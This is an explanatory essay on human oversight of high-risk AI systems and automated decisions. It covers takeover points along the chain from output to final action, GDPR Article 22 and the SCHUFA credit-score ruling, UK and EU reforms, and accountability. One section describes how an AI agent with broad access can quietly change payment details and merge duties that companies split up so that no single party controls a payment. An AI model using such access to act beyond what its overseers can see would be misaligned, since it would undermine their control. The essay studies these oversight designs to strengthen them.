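# Human Takeover Points in High-Risk AI Systems, and Why Regulators Focus on the Final Action

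## From an AI system's output to an action with consequences

A human takeover point is a point in an automated process where a person can approve, refuse, change, take over or stop what the system is doing. These points matter most for high-risk systems, which the European Union's AI Act defines by a list of sensitive uses, with extra duties for the companies that supply and use them. Much of the regulation in this area separately covers whether the model's answer was right and who controlled the step that turned it into a refusal, a dismissal, a publication or a payment. Understanding who controlled that step requires following the answer through the process until it has an effect, as in the example of a supplier invoice for €4,800.

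| Link | What it is | With the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Output | What a model produces before anyone acts on it: a score, a label, a text | The system extracts the supplier's name, the amount, the due date and the account number |
| Recommendation | An output that proposes a step | The system proposes paying €4,800 to that account on the 30th |
| Decision | The choice that settles what will happen | A manager approves the payment |
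| Final action | The step that gives the decision effect | The accounting software sends the payment order to the bank |
| Effect | What is different in the world afterwards | The money sits in someone else's account |

The links are not always separate. A company may let its system pay small invoices without a manager's approval, in which case the software also makes the decision. The law doesn't always separate the links where the table does, either. In the SCHUFA case, discussed in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself amount to an automated decision.

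### One mistake, followed down the chain

Suppose the system matches the invoice to the wrong supplier in the company's list, a firm with a similar name, and retrieves that firm's account number.

While the mistake is only an output, it has almost no consequences, and anyone who compares the invoice with the record can correct it. Once it has become a proposal with an amount and a date, a clerk can still reject it in a minute or two. After the manager approves the payment, the company can still reverse the decision without asking anyone outside, but someone has to notice the mistake, and few people have a reason to look again after an approval.

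The order then goes to the bank. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015), which governs payment services, does not let a payer revoke an order once the payer's bank has received it. If the order has an agreed future date, however, the payer can revoke it until the end of the business day before. So if the manager approves on the 12th a payment dated the 30th, the company can still revoke it for more than two weeks, but it loses that option if she ticks "pay now". After the deadline, a revocation needs the bank's agreement.

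The money normally reaches the other bank by the end of the following business day. The directive treats an order as correctly executed if the money went to the account number on it, even if the name does not match. If the customer supplied the wrong number, the bank is not liable. It must make "reasonable efforts" to get the money back, and it may charge for them if the contract allows that. If those efforts fail, the customer can ask for the information needed to bring a legal claim. A clerk could have corrected the number in a minute before the payment was sent, but recovering the money now depends on two banks, a firm that never expected it, and possibly a court, while the real supplier remains unpaid.

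The nearest figures on how much money comes back at that stage concern fraud. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) runs a team that tries to freeze transfers people made under false pretences. IC3's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* describes how the team sends the transaction details to a contact at the receiving bank and asks for a freeze. In 2025 the team handled 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion in attempted theft and froze $679 million, or 58%, according to Security Point Break (2026), a cybersecurity news site. Someone who misdirects a payment by mistake can also only ask for the money back, and might do better than that because the recipient is not hiding, or worse because no federal team is calling the bank.

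The size of an error can matter much less than the link at which someone catches it. In April 2024, a human error with no AI involved led Citigroup to credit a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Fortune (2025) reported that two employees missed the error, a third caught it 90 minutes after posting, and the bank classed it as a near miss because no funds had left. Citi said in a statement carried by The Independent that the error was "between two Citi ledger accounts", where the bank could reverse the entry itself. Correcting it took a few hours of work, whereas the €4,800 that went to the wrong firm may be lost entirely.

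### Places where a person can step in

A company can put a person at several places along this chain, and the powers that go with each place differ.

The simplest takeover point is an approval point, where the system prepares the payment order but sends nothing until a person agrees. Overriding means replacing a result the system has already reached. If the system has blocked an invoice as a duplicate, a clerk who knows that the supplier delivered twice can unblock it. A clerk can also go further and take over the task, dropping the system's work and finishing by hand, for example because the invoice is handwritten and mixes two currencies. This requires a clerk who still knows how to do the job. Stopping the system affects every case at once. If forty proposals in a row carry the same account number, somebody should halt the payment run before working out why. The system then has to stop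 in a state that people can sort out, with a clear record of which orders were sent and which were not.

Reviewing afterwards differs from all of these because the action has already been taken. An auditor who checks fifty of last month's payments and finds one that went to the wrong firm can start recovering the money, but she cannot refuse the payment. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, argue that when an AI system asks for consent after it has committed an irreversible act, the exchange is "notification rather than control".

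Baum and Laux reach a similar conclusion by asking what a review can still change. In their account, a weekly audit affects the system's future behaviour but not the decision already taken. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) studied this type of arrangement. Tutors read the records of students' chats with an AI and gave structured feedback on its answers. The feedback may improve later answers, but the students had already received the earlier ones.

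A human check is in time if the person can still step in before the system's output takes effect, however much time has passed. If a company holds all payment orders until a Friday check and releases them only afterwards, the check may come four days after the system's proposal and still be in time. Baum and Laux group this kind of delayed check with live monitoring for that reason. Citi's third employee was also in time, despite a delay of an hour and a half, because the money was still inside the bank.

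Audits are still useful. An auditor who finds the mismatch can correct the supplier list, so next month's payments will go to the right firm. Her review is a takeover point for those payments, but it only reports the error in the one already sent.

### In the loop and on the loop

Two designs for the manager's part can look almost the same on her screen. In one, the payment waits until she clicks "approve". In the other, it goes out at five o'clock unless she clicks "block". If she is ill that day, the supplier does not get paid under the first design, while under the second every proposed payment goes through, including the bad ones.

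The first design has a human in the loop, who must act before the system's result takes effect. The second has a human on the loop, who watches the system act by itself and can intervene. Baum and Laux call the first person a gate and the second a switch, and distinguish them by their causal role. No result comes about without the gate, while the switch is not needed in normal operation and changes the outcome only by intervening. They also show how easily this difference is missed. An influential scale of automation levels, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, puts a computer that acts "if the human approves" at level 5 and one that allows a limited time for a veto at level 6. The two levels are adjacent, but if the person does nothing, the computer doesn't act at level 5 and does act at level 6.

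Whether someone is in or on the loop also depends on the step. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks its driver to confirm lane changes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could react. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. The driver can't intervene in the braking as it happens, though a person may be able to adjust its sensitivity in advance. Similarly, a payment system might require approval above €10,000, allow time for a veto below that, and have no check on how it reads invoices. An outsider told only that such a system "has a human in the loop" wouldn't know which steps a person can control.

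The phrase "in the loop" is also used loosely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to three sources: aviation, where the person prevents accidents; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises force; and machine learning, where the person supplies feedback or labels for training. Someone who labels training data is "in the loop" in the third sense but has no say over any particular payment.

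Baum and Laux draw a stronger conclusion from their distinction, that oversight proper belongs on the loop. They regard a person who must click for the process to run as a working part of it, and a manager who clicks through everything as overseeing nothing. The second claim is hard to dispute, but the first seems too strict for the invoice. A manager who has the purchase order and sends back bad payments both performs a necessary step and corrects the system. Baum and Laux do allow one person to hold both roles, but warn that the roles are in tension. The manager's position in the chain determines only whether she could stop the payment, while her time, information and competence determine whether she would notice a problem.

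### What AI agents change

The system described so far does one thing per invoice, whereas an AI agent plans and carries out several steps with software tools. A chatbot only replies in text. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a similar working definition of an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or messaging other agents. Zhu and Cai add that the model is only one component. Ordinary software called the harness surrounds the model and holds the tools, passwords and permission checks. Depending on the harness, the same model may be able to empty an account or unable to make any payment.

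An agent asked to "settle this month's invoices" may open a mailbox, download 120 attachments, look up purchase orders, compare supplier records, correct one of them, write to a supplier about a missing reference, draft the payment orders and release them. Most of these hundreds of steps only read or rearrange information inside the company, but the email to the supplier and the release of the payment orders have effects outside it.

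Anthropic's data suggest that this proportion is typical. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from its customers, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a client. At that rate, a run of 300 calls would contain two or three if irreversible calls were spread evenly, though they surely are not. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a person in the loop "in some way", which is a looser standard than a required approval. Claude, Anthropic's own model, made these estimates call by call from one provider's traffic, so they cannot show how single steps add up over a whole task. Nearly half of the sample was software work, where people can often undo a change. An agent in a payments department would presumably take a larger share of irreversible actions.

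Hundreds of steps are too many to approve one at a time. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who face intermediate actions faster than they can meaningfully review them. In Anthropic's sample, 87% of calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Newer users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session the figure was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to around 9%. Users had moved from approving individual actions (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (on the loop). Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible for code. They would be less reassuring for a payment run, where the interruption has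 to come before the bank receives the order.

The usual approach is to reserve human decisions for the few steps that matter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for human decisions at defined points, chosen according to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, says that deleting files, sending emails and making purchases always warrant approval, while reading files or searching the web generally does not.

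However, a step with serious consequences can look minor. When the agent corrects a supplier's bank details, it changes one field in an internal database, which anyone can change back, but that field determines where the money goes three steps later. A manager who approves the plan "pay 120 invoices" will not see the change, and if she reviews every step instead, she may overlook "the one consequential call among hundreds". Zhu and Cai describe both failures. Companies used to guard against this partly by dividing the work, so that whoever could edit the supplier list could not also release payments. An agent with access to email, purchasing, accounting and payment systems can bring those separate controls under a single identity, as the payments news site PYMNTS warned in *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026).

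### Three kinds of final action

Payments are only one sort of final action, and what "undo" means varies with the sort.

An organisation can usually reverse a decision to refuse a loan, stop a benefit, reject an applicant or dismiss an employee, but reversal does not undo the months someone spent without the income. The person affected is often not the one who operates the system or approves its outputs, so a takeover point inside the organisation does not help them unless they are also notified and able to object.

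Official releases are publications and filings, such as statistics, public warnings and court documents, that others rely on because of who issued them. The issuer can withdraw a release, but a correction seldom reaches everyone who acted on the original.

Legal and financial commitments are payments, trades and contracts. Undoing one usually requires the consent of another party, who may have good reasons to refuse. Some actions belong to two kinds at once. For example, a dismissal decides what happens to a person and also ends a contract, and one click may send the letter that does both.

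## When an output already counts as a decision

In the invoice example, the software proposes a payment and a manager approves it, so it is easy to tell who decided. This is often harder with decisions about people. A bank employee may sign every loan refusal without contributing any judgment beyond a computer-generated score. European data protection law restricts decisions made by a machine alone. Whether the restriction applies to the bank depends on whether the decision was the score or the employee's signature.

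The restriction is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted the article in December 2023, in the SCHUFA case, *OQ v Land Hessen*, and ruled that the credit score itself counted as a decision.

### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR does not define "decision", but one of its recitals, the explanatory passages that precede the articles of an EU law, gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruiting without any human intervention. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making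 from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the example of a video service that recommends films based on a customer's viewing history. It treats the recommendation as an automated decision, but one whose effect is typically too minor to count. Article 22 protects only natural persons, so it does not cover a wrong payment to a limited company.

An organisation may leave a decision entirely to a machine only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards, and the CJEU held that these include the same rights. Decisions based on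 sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnic origin or political opinions, also require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Organisations must tell people that they use automated decision-making and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Article 22 does not apply if someone takes a real part before the decision is made. Where it does apply, the human intervention among its safeguards comes after the automated decision, and in the contract and consent cases the organisation has to provide it only if the person affected asks. A lender that relies on consent can therefore comply without anyone looking at most of its refusals.

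The CJEU held that Article 22, though worded as a "right", prohibits in principle the automated decisions it covers. A company that makes such decisions when no exception applies therefore breaks the law even if no customer objects.

### How a score became a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that predicts how likely people are to meet their payment commitments. It scores a person by placing them in a group with similar characteristics and assuming they will behave as the group has. After SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about a woman, whom the court calls OQ, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held and to erase some that she said was wrong.

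SCHUFA told OQ her score, which Nathan Genicot gives as 85.96% in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), and described its methods in broad terms. Citing trade secrecy, it refused to disclose which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It maintained that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. OQ complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner, who rejected the complaint in 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether producing the score was already an automated decision.

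The CJEU considered each element of Article 22 in turn. It read "decision" broadly, because the article covers acts that significantly affect someone as well as acts with legal effects, and because the recital adds that a decision "may include a measure". The result of a creditworthiness calculation can therefore be a decision. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. On the effects, the court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that banks refused consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases" when the score was insufficient. A score with that much influence affected applicants significantly, even though the bank issued the refusal.

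The result depends largely on this finding of fact. Genicot points out that the real dispute was whether the score determined the outcome for the applicant, and that the court treated this as a question of effects when it belonged under the meaning of "decision". The court held only that this score was a decision, given how the banks used it.

The CJEU then considered what would happen if only the bank's action could count as a decision and the score were mere preparation. OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have taken an automated decision. She might be able to demand one from the bank, if the bank's refusal itself fell under Article 22, but the bank generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores and so couldn't explain them. The court also saw a risk of circumvention, since the score would not have to meet the article's exceptions and safeguards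 while still producing the effects the article is meant to control.

The court therefore ruled that a credit agency takes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a third party "draws strongly" to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. Such a score is unlawful unless an exception covers it. The only exception that might have covered SCHUFA's scores was a provision of German data protection law. The Wiesbaden judges seriously doubted that this provision was compatible with EU law, partly because it regulates the use of scores and not their production, and the CJEU left that question to them. If the provision was incompatible, SCHUFA, which had never refused anyone a loan, would be acting without a legal basis and in breach of the prohibition.

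### What "draws strongly" leaves unclear

The judgment describes the score's influence in three ways. The bank "draws strongly" on it, it plays a "determining role", and a low score leads to refusal in almost all cases. A bank might give the score more weight than any other factor and still lend to a third of the people with low scores. That bank draws strongly on the score in the ordinary sense, but a low score does not determine its decision. The court did not have to choose between the descriptions, because all three were true on the Wiesbaden court's findings.

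The finding concerned only insufficient scores, so the position of people with good scores is less certain. A bank might refuse nearly everyone below its threshold and then check income, debts and employment for everyone above it. If an applicant passes the threshold but is refused because of her income, the score did not cause the refusal, and it is hard to see why it should count as the decision.

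A high refusal rate is also weaker evidence of reliance on a score than it looks. If a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores, its staff may have followed the score each time, or they may have read every file carefully and found that the score was usually right. To tell which happened, a court would need other evidence, such as how the staff handled files in which the documents contradicted the score.

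Genicot observes that the same credit score could be a decision if one bank uses it as its only criterion, but not if another treats it as one element among several. The agency that produces the score has to inform people about automated decisions before it processes their data, so it would have to know in advance how each customer will use the score. Genicot credits this point to Binns and Veale. Employers and insurers also use credit scores, which adds to the uncertainty.

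He suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision, and mentions the US Fair Credit Reporting Act as a possible model. That law requires agencies to disclose a score to the consumer for a reasonable fee, along with the key factors that lowered it, however the score is later used. This would be much easier to apply. However, the American rule only requires disclosure, whereas Article 22 is a prohibition, and extending Article 22 to all scores would require agencies to find an exception even for scores that hardly influence anyone. Requiring disclosure for all scores without extending the prohibition would close the gap in explanation that worried the CJEU and leave the rest of Article 22 for scores that settle the outcome.

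### Decisions made in stages

The SCHUFA case involved two companies, but a single organisation can split a decision the same way if its software sorts the cases and a person signs off on the results.

Suppose an employer receives 600 applications for a post, software ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 50 and picks one. The other 550 candidates are rejected without anyone at the company looking at their applications. The recruiter chose how many applications to read and whom to hire, but only the software evaluated those 550 candidates. A rank below 50 always led to rejection, which is a tighter connection than the one between SCHUFA's scores and the banks' refusals. On the CJEU's reasoning, the ranking looks like a solely automated decision for the 550, but not for the 50 whose applications the recruiter read.

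The ICO's draft guidance interprets UK law, so it does not settle what Article 22 means in the EU, but it supports the same reading. Under the guidance, occasional spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks still have no meaningful human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count either.

Even if a person chose the cut-off, the ranking is still the software's judgement about people. The ICO accepts that some automatic outcomes are really human decisions. If a business decides in advance which payment cards it takes, the terminal that rejects a card only applies that rule. The ICO contrasts this with a lettings platform whose system judges a person by analysing their letting history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour, and then allows or blocks the lease. "Read the first 50" is a human rule, but the software determines who is in the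 first 50 by evaluating people, as the lettings system does.

On this test, a rule that refuses credit to anyone with two missed payments is a human decision, while a model trained on thousands of past loans is evaluating the applicant. A scorecard falls in between if a credit manager chose its twelve factors and set the weight of each, because she made all the judgements in advance but none about the particular applicant.

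Suppose a benefits office lets its system grant straightforward claims and send doubtful ones to a caseworker. The automatic grants are still decisions with legal effects, because the ICO counts approving a benefit as well as refusing one, though few people will contest them. If the system instead refuses hopeless claims and refers borderline ones, no human reads the refused claims. A referral may also affect a claimant significantly if she misses the rent while waiting six weeks for a caseworker. Similarly, the ICO says that when a system freezes a bank account on suspicion of fraud, this can be a significant decision because of the effect on the person's finances.

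A computer can issue a letter on which nobody has decided anything. For example, a tax office's letter program might insert the wrong paragraph and tell a taxpayer that the office accepts her instalment plan, although no official has considered the plan and the software has evaluated nothing about her. The ICO describes a decision as a conclusion or outcome "reached after consideration or analysis", and the GDPR's recital refers to decisions that evaluate personal aspects of someone. On either description the letter may contain no decision, in which case rules on automated decisions would not help her. She may still have relied on the letter and spent the money, but other areas of law would determine whether the office must keep its promise.

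### The UK: permission with safeguards

After leaving the EU, the United Kingdom kept the GDPR as domestic law under its original title, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (2026), the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox calls this a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards" and notes that the change is not retroactive.

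| | EU: Article 22 | UK: Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A machine may not take a significant decision alone | A machine may take a significant decision alone |
| Departures from it | Contract, authorisation by law, explicit consent | Restrictions on sensitive data and on one legal basis for using data |
| Human involvement | The text sets no threshold | A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" |
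| Safeguards | Human intervention, a chance to give one's view, a right to contest; other articles add information | Information, a chance to make representations, human intervention, a right to contest |

The legal basis in the table is "recognised legitimate interest", a set of public-interest purposes that the law approves in advance, so an organisation relying on it need not weigh the effect on the people concerned. That organisation may not leave a significant decision to a machine.

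A lender in Germany that lets software refuse credit applicants must show that automating the decision is necessary for the contract, that a law authorises it or that the applicant explicitly agreed. A lender in Britain needs none of these if it uses no sensitive data, but it still needs a lawful basis for using applicants' data, and it must tell them about the decision and give them a way to object and reach a human being.

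One advantage of the UK approach is that more companies may admit that a machine makes the decision. Under a ban, a company has a strong reason to put someone in front of a screen to click "confirm", because the process may be illegal unless it can show that a person took part. Under the UK rules, showing this only releases the company from the safeguards. The disadvantage is that nobody will look at the cases of applicants who don't know they can object, or who give up.

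The new text also lets the Secretary of State make regulations, which Parliament must approve, on what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement or as a similarly significant effect. The Act already requires organisations to consider how far profiling produced the decision when they assess whether human involvement was meaningful. Erskine-Fox reports that the ICO consulted on its draft guidance until 29 May 2026. The ICO's working definition of a decision covers outcomes that "impact or influence actions taken", without requiring the influence to be strong, so it is broad enough to include a credit score.

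Police and intelligence services have separate rules. Under the *Data Protection Act 2018*, as amended, law enforcement bodies need the safeguards only for decisions with adverse effects. They can skip the safeguards for certain reasons, such as protecting an investigation, if they reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable. For the intelligence services, the restrictions apply only to "entirely" automated decisions, and a decision is not entirely automated if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An analyst who could have stepped in but never did would seem to be enough to take a decision outside the restrictions. In Baum and Laux's terms, a switch that nobody touches is enough, whereas the general UK rule requires someone to take an actual part in the decision.

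### The EU's proposed amendment

The EU is debating its own revision of Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. The Commission proposed replacing the "right not to be subject" with a rule that a significant decision may be solely automated only in listed cases. The list kept the three existing exceptions. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, also criticised a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

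The critics seem to overstate the change. "Only if" and "not unless" allow the same things, and the CJEU already reads the article as a prohibition with three exceptions. Losing the word "right" might weaken an individual's claim in some disputes, but another phrase in the Commission's proposal could matter more, because it would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Under current law, an applicant can at least argue that a bank with a loan department does not need to decide by machine. The proposal would remove that argument and much of the current meaning of "necessary".

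Member state governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, resisted part of this. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early Council text that appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 alone. The Council's later draft of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), amends the article but opens it with the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision. Its recital still allows a company to automate a decision that a human could also have taken. The draft would thus restore the form of the ban while keeping the more generous reading of the contract exception.

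The Council announced its agreed negotiating position on 21 October 2026, in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The wording on Article 22 may have changed since May, and Lexie White's report, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, concentrates on personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting. Negotiations between the institutions can start once the European Parliament also has a position. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR changes, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that scores them on privacy.

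Another part of the package may matter as much for someone in OQ's position. She learned her score by asking for her data, and the Commission proposed to let companies refuse access requests made for purposes other than data protection. A study for the European Trade Union Institute tested the proposals on four past workplace cases, including one in which Uber drivers had used access rights to find out how the platform's systems affected their work. The study argues that similar results would become harder to achieve, according to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* on the news site netzpolitik.org. The Council's May draft is narrower and lets a company refuse on this ground only if it can demonstrate an abusive intention. Until the Parliament and the Council agree on a text, Article 22 applies in the EU as the CJEU interpreted it in SCHUFA.

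## Why rules attach to the final action, and where they do not

Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the same way to a credit score that predicts well and to one that predicts badly. It restricts the machine's control over the outcome, so a lender cannot escape it by proving that the score was right. Other rules on AI work similarly, and they favour putting a person just before the final action. Five premises support writing rules this way:

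1. Harm arises when something takes effect.
2. The same output is harmless in one use and grave in another, so nobody can judge it alone.
3. The last step is the last chance to prevent what nobody can undo.
4. Someone identifiable must answer for the act.
5. Organisations owe a human judgement to the people they seriously affect.

The premises about effects, uses and timing are about preventing mistakes, so they would matter much less if systems made none. The premises about responsibility and human judgement would apply even to a system that was always right. Proof that a system is accurate therefore reduces the need to catch errors, but it does not make anyone responsible for a refusal.

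### Harm arises when something takes effect

Suppose software in a call centre wrongly rates an employee as slow. If nobody opens the file, she keeps her job and her pay. The harm starts when a manager refuses her a bonus or dismisses her because of the rating. Many ratings never lead to such a decision, so a regulator who examined every rating would spend much of the time on harmless ones. A rule on dismissals covers the ratings that lead to one, and it also protects her if the manager made the mistake.

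Some outputs do harm without any further step. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amends the AI Act and bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of people who have not consented. Its recitals class such images as sexual violence and abuse. (The proposed changes to the GDPR are separate.) A woman who finds such an image of herself on a colleague's laptop has a complaint even if he never sent it to anyone. One could reasonably count generating the image as the final action, but regulators would then have to look at outputs whenever the output is itself the harm.

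Harm that builds up over many small acts is a harder problem. Suppose a delivery platform's software sends a courier 20 jobs a day that pay on average 50 cents less than his colleagues' jobs. No single job does him noticeable harm, but over 250 working days he loses €2,500. A dispatcher who had to approve each job would see them one at a time and find nothing wrong.

The AI Act deals with part of this problem by regulating the software instead of the single job. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 on which systems count as high-risk leave out routine decisions at work that do not materially change a worker's rights or obligations, according to a law firm's summary, Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026). The draft also distinguishes software that allocates work by personal traits or behaviour, such as punctuality, from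 software that uses only neutral facts, such as distance. If the courier gets worse jobs because the software rates him as slow to respond, the software may be high-risk even though no single job matters. It is not high-risk if he gets them because he lives far from the expensive restaurants, although he loses the same €2,500.

The courier's case fits the premise, since he is still harmed by effects. But the effect is a yearly total, and it results from the choice of allocation formula. Protecting him requires controlling changes to the formula and comparing what different couriers earn, and a rule about individual jobs does not require either.

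### The same output in different uses

The call centre's software might also analyse a phone call and suggest how the employee could have handled it better. Hogan Lovells report that, under the draft guidelines, a system that supports workers without pressing them to be more productive should not count as high-risk if only the worker sees its outputs. If the same analysis also goes to the employee's manager, that exclusion no longer applies.

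Whether the AI Act treats a system as high-risk depends on its "intended purpose", according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Act defines this as the use the provider intends, as shown by its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The same model can therefore be part of a high-risk system at one company and an almost unregulated one at another.

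However, people can assess an output before anyone uses it, and the premise goes too far if it denies this. Whether the account number that software extracts from an invoice matches the one on the invoice does not depend on what the company does next. A credit model that overestimates the risk of lending to people under 25 does so for every bank that buys it. The provider can find that flaw with one test, whereas forty banks would each have to discover it from their own refusals. But nobody can know how much a given error matters without knowing how the output will be used.

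The premise is harder to apply to general-purpose systems, such as chatbots, because their providers can truthfully say that they do not know what customers will do with them. In the draft, the Commission answers that if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes it. Hogan Lovells call this "a very significant expansion" of the high-risk rules. On this reading, the use still determines a system's status, but it may be a use that no customer has tried yet.

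### The last chance to prevent what nobody can undo

A check just before the final action can catch errors from any earlier stage, including a change that an AI agent made to a supplier's bank details after a clerk verified them. An earlier check may be more thorough, but it cannot cover what happens afterwards.

The difficulty with regulating the final action is that software may already have narrowed the options the person chooses from. Suppose a housing office has 200 empty flats, and its software shows the officer three of them for each family. For one family, she compares the three carefully and picks the best, but she cannot see that one of the other 197 is on the ground floor and next to the clinic where the father has dialysis. She made a real choice, but the software's selection of the three flats affected the family more.

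The European Commission illustrates this with visa files. A system that scans documents, sorts them into fixed folders such as "travel itinerary" and marks exact duplicates may escape high-risk status. It cannot do so if it ranks documents by their value, filters them out or hides them, labels them "useful" or "less useful", or suggests next steps. The official who decides on the visa may never learn which documents the system filtered out or hid. The Commission also states that a system intended to produce a specific recommendation on a case "plays a decisive role" in the assessment, even though a human then decides.

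The answer to this objection depends on whether the narrowing has already closed off an option. The ground-floor flat stays empty until someone else signs a lease, so the officer still has a real last chance to choose it if she can search all 200 flats and has a reason to do so. But if software ranks a job applicant too low for the recruiter to read her application, and the rejection email goes out the same night, the last step in her case is already over. "The last step" therefore has to mean the last step for each person affected, and one process can contain several. If a company puts its only takeover point at the end of its own process, that may be too late for most of the people affected.

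### Someone must answer for the act

A person who loses a benefit needs to know whom to complain to, and a court needs someone it can order to put things right. The final action is a convenient place to look for them, because it usually leaves a signature, a login or a letterhead. By contrast, an output may come from a model that one company trained, a second adapted and a third runs.

Attaching rules to the final action can put blame on the wrong person. Suppose a benefits officer has seven and a half hours a day to review 300 files, each with a recommendation from the system. That leaves her 90 seconds per file. She cannot see how the system reached its recommendation, and her manager measures her speed. If she signs a wrongful refusal, the claimant sees her name on the letter, but not the names of the manager who set the quota or the engineers who trained the model.

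Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the person nearest to an automated system who absorbs the blame when it fails. This protects the system and the companies behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Ben Wagner describes a similar position as "liable, but not in control". A rule about the final action can make this problem worse, because it gives an organisation a reason to add a perfunctory signature instead of repairing a faulty system.

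One reply is that answering for an act need not mean taking personal blame for it. The GDPR and the AI Act place their duties mainly on organisations, so a claimant can complain about the benefits office without first proving that the officer was careless. Responsibility within and between organisations can then depend on who has control. The Commission applied this idea in separate guidelines on when companies must disclose that they used AI. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) describes the "deployer" in those guidelines as whoever takes responsibility for deciding to use a system and for how it is used, even without technical control. A company that hires an advertising agency and lets it decide whether to use AI is not the deployer, but a brand that selects the tools and directs their use probably is.

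The amended AI Act also places duties on companies earlier in the supply chain. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that when one company turns another's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must supply information, technical access and assistance. Breaching these duties can cost up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. This should make it harder for a software company to leave its customer's staff to explain a system they cannot inspect.

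The allocation of responsibility is even more detailed for makers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines a part of the EU's code for these models that requires providers to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance about it. Providers must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The benefits officer had responsibility without any of these. The code does not protect her, because it concerns large-scale risks from models, but checking whether the person who signs has adequate resources is a good test of whether the signature is meaningful.

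### A human judgement for the person affected

Some people would object to a machine's refusal even if it were correct, partly because a machine may treat them as members of a group, as SCHUFA's scoring does, when they want someone to consider their own case. A person can respond to a fact that nobody anticipated when the system was built, or decide that the usual rule would be cruel to a particular applicant. Applicants may also want to speak to someone with the power to say yes.

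But human judgement can be worse than the machine's. If software wrongly refuses 4 of every 100 creditworthy applicants and loan officers wrongly refuse 8, a rule that gives everyone a human decision denies loans to four more creditworthy people in every 100, who may take little comfort from having had a person's attention. People can also be tired or prejudiced, and a decision can depend on who gets the file. For this reason, the AI Act leaves room for software that checks people's decisions. One of its exemptions from high-risk status covers software that looks for inconsistencies in a teacher's grading, provided that it does not replace or influence the teacher's completed assessment without proper human review.

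The strength of this objection depends on why the organisation owes people a human judgement. If the reason is accuracy, the objection holds wherever the machine demonstrably makes fewer mistakes. Measuring mistakes requires a right answer to compare with, such as whether the borrower repaid. An error rate is much harder to define for decisions on whether a tenant's late payments deserve eviction, because people who agree on all the facts may disagree about the outcome.

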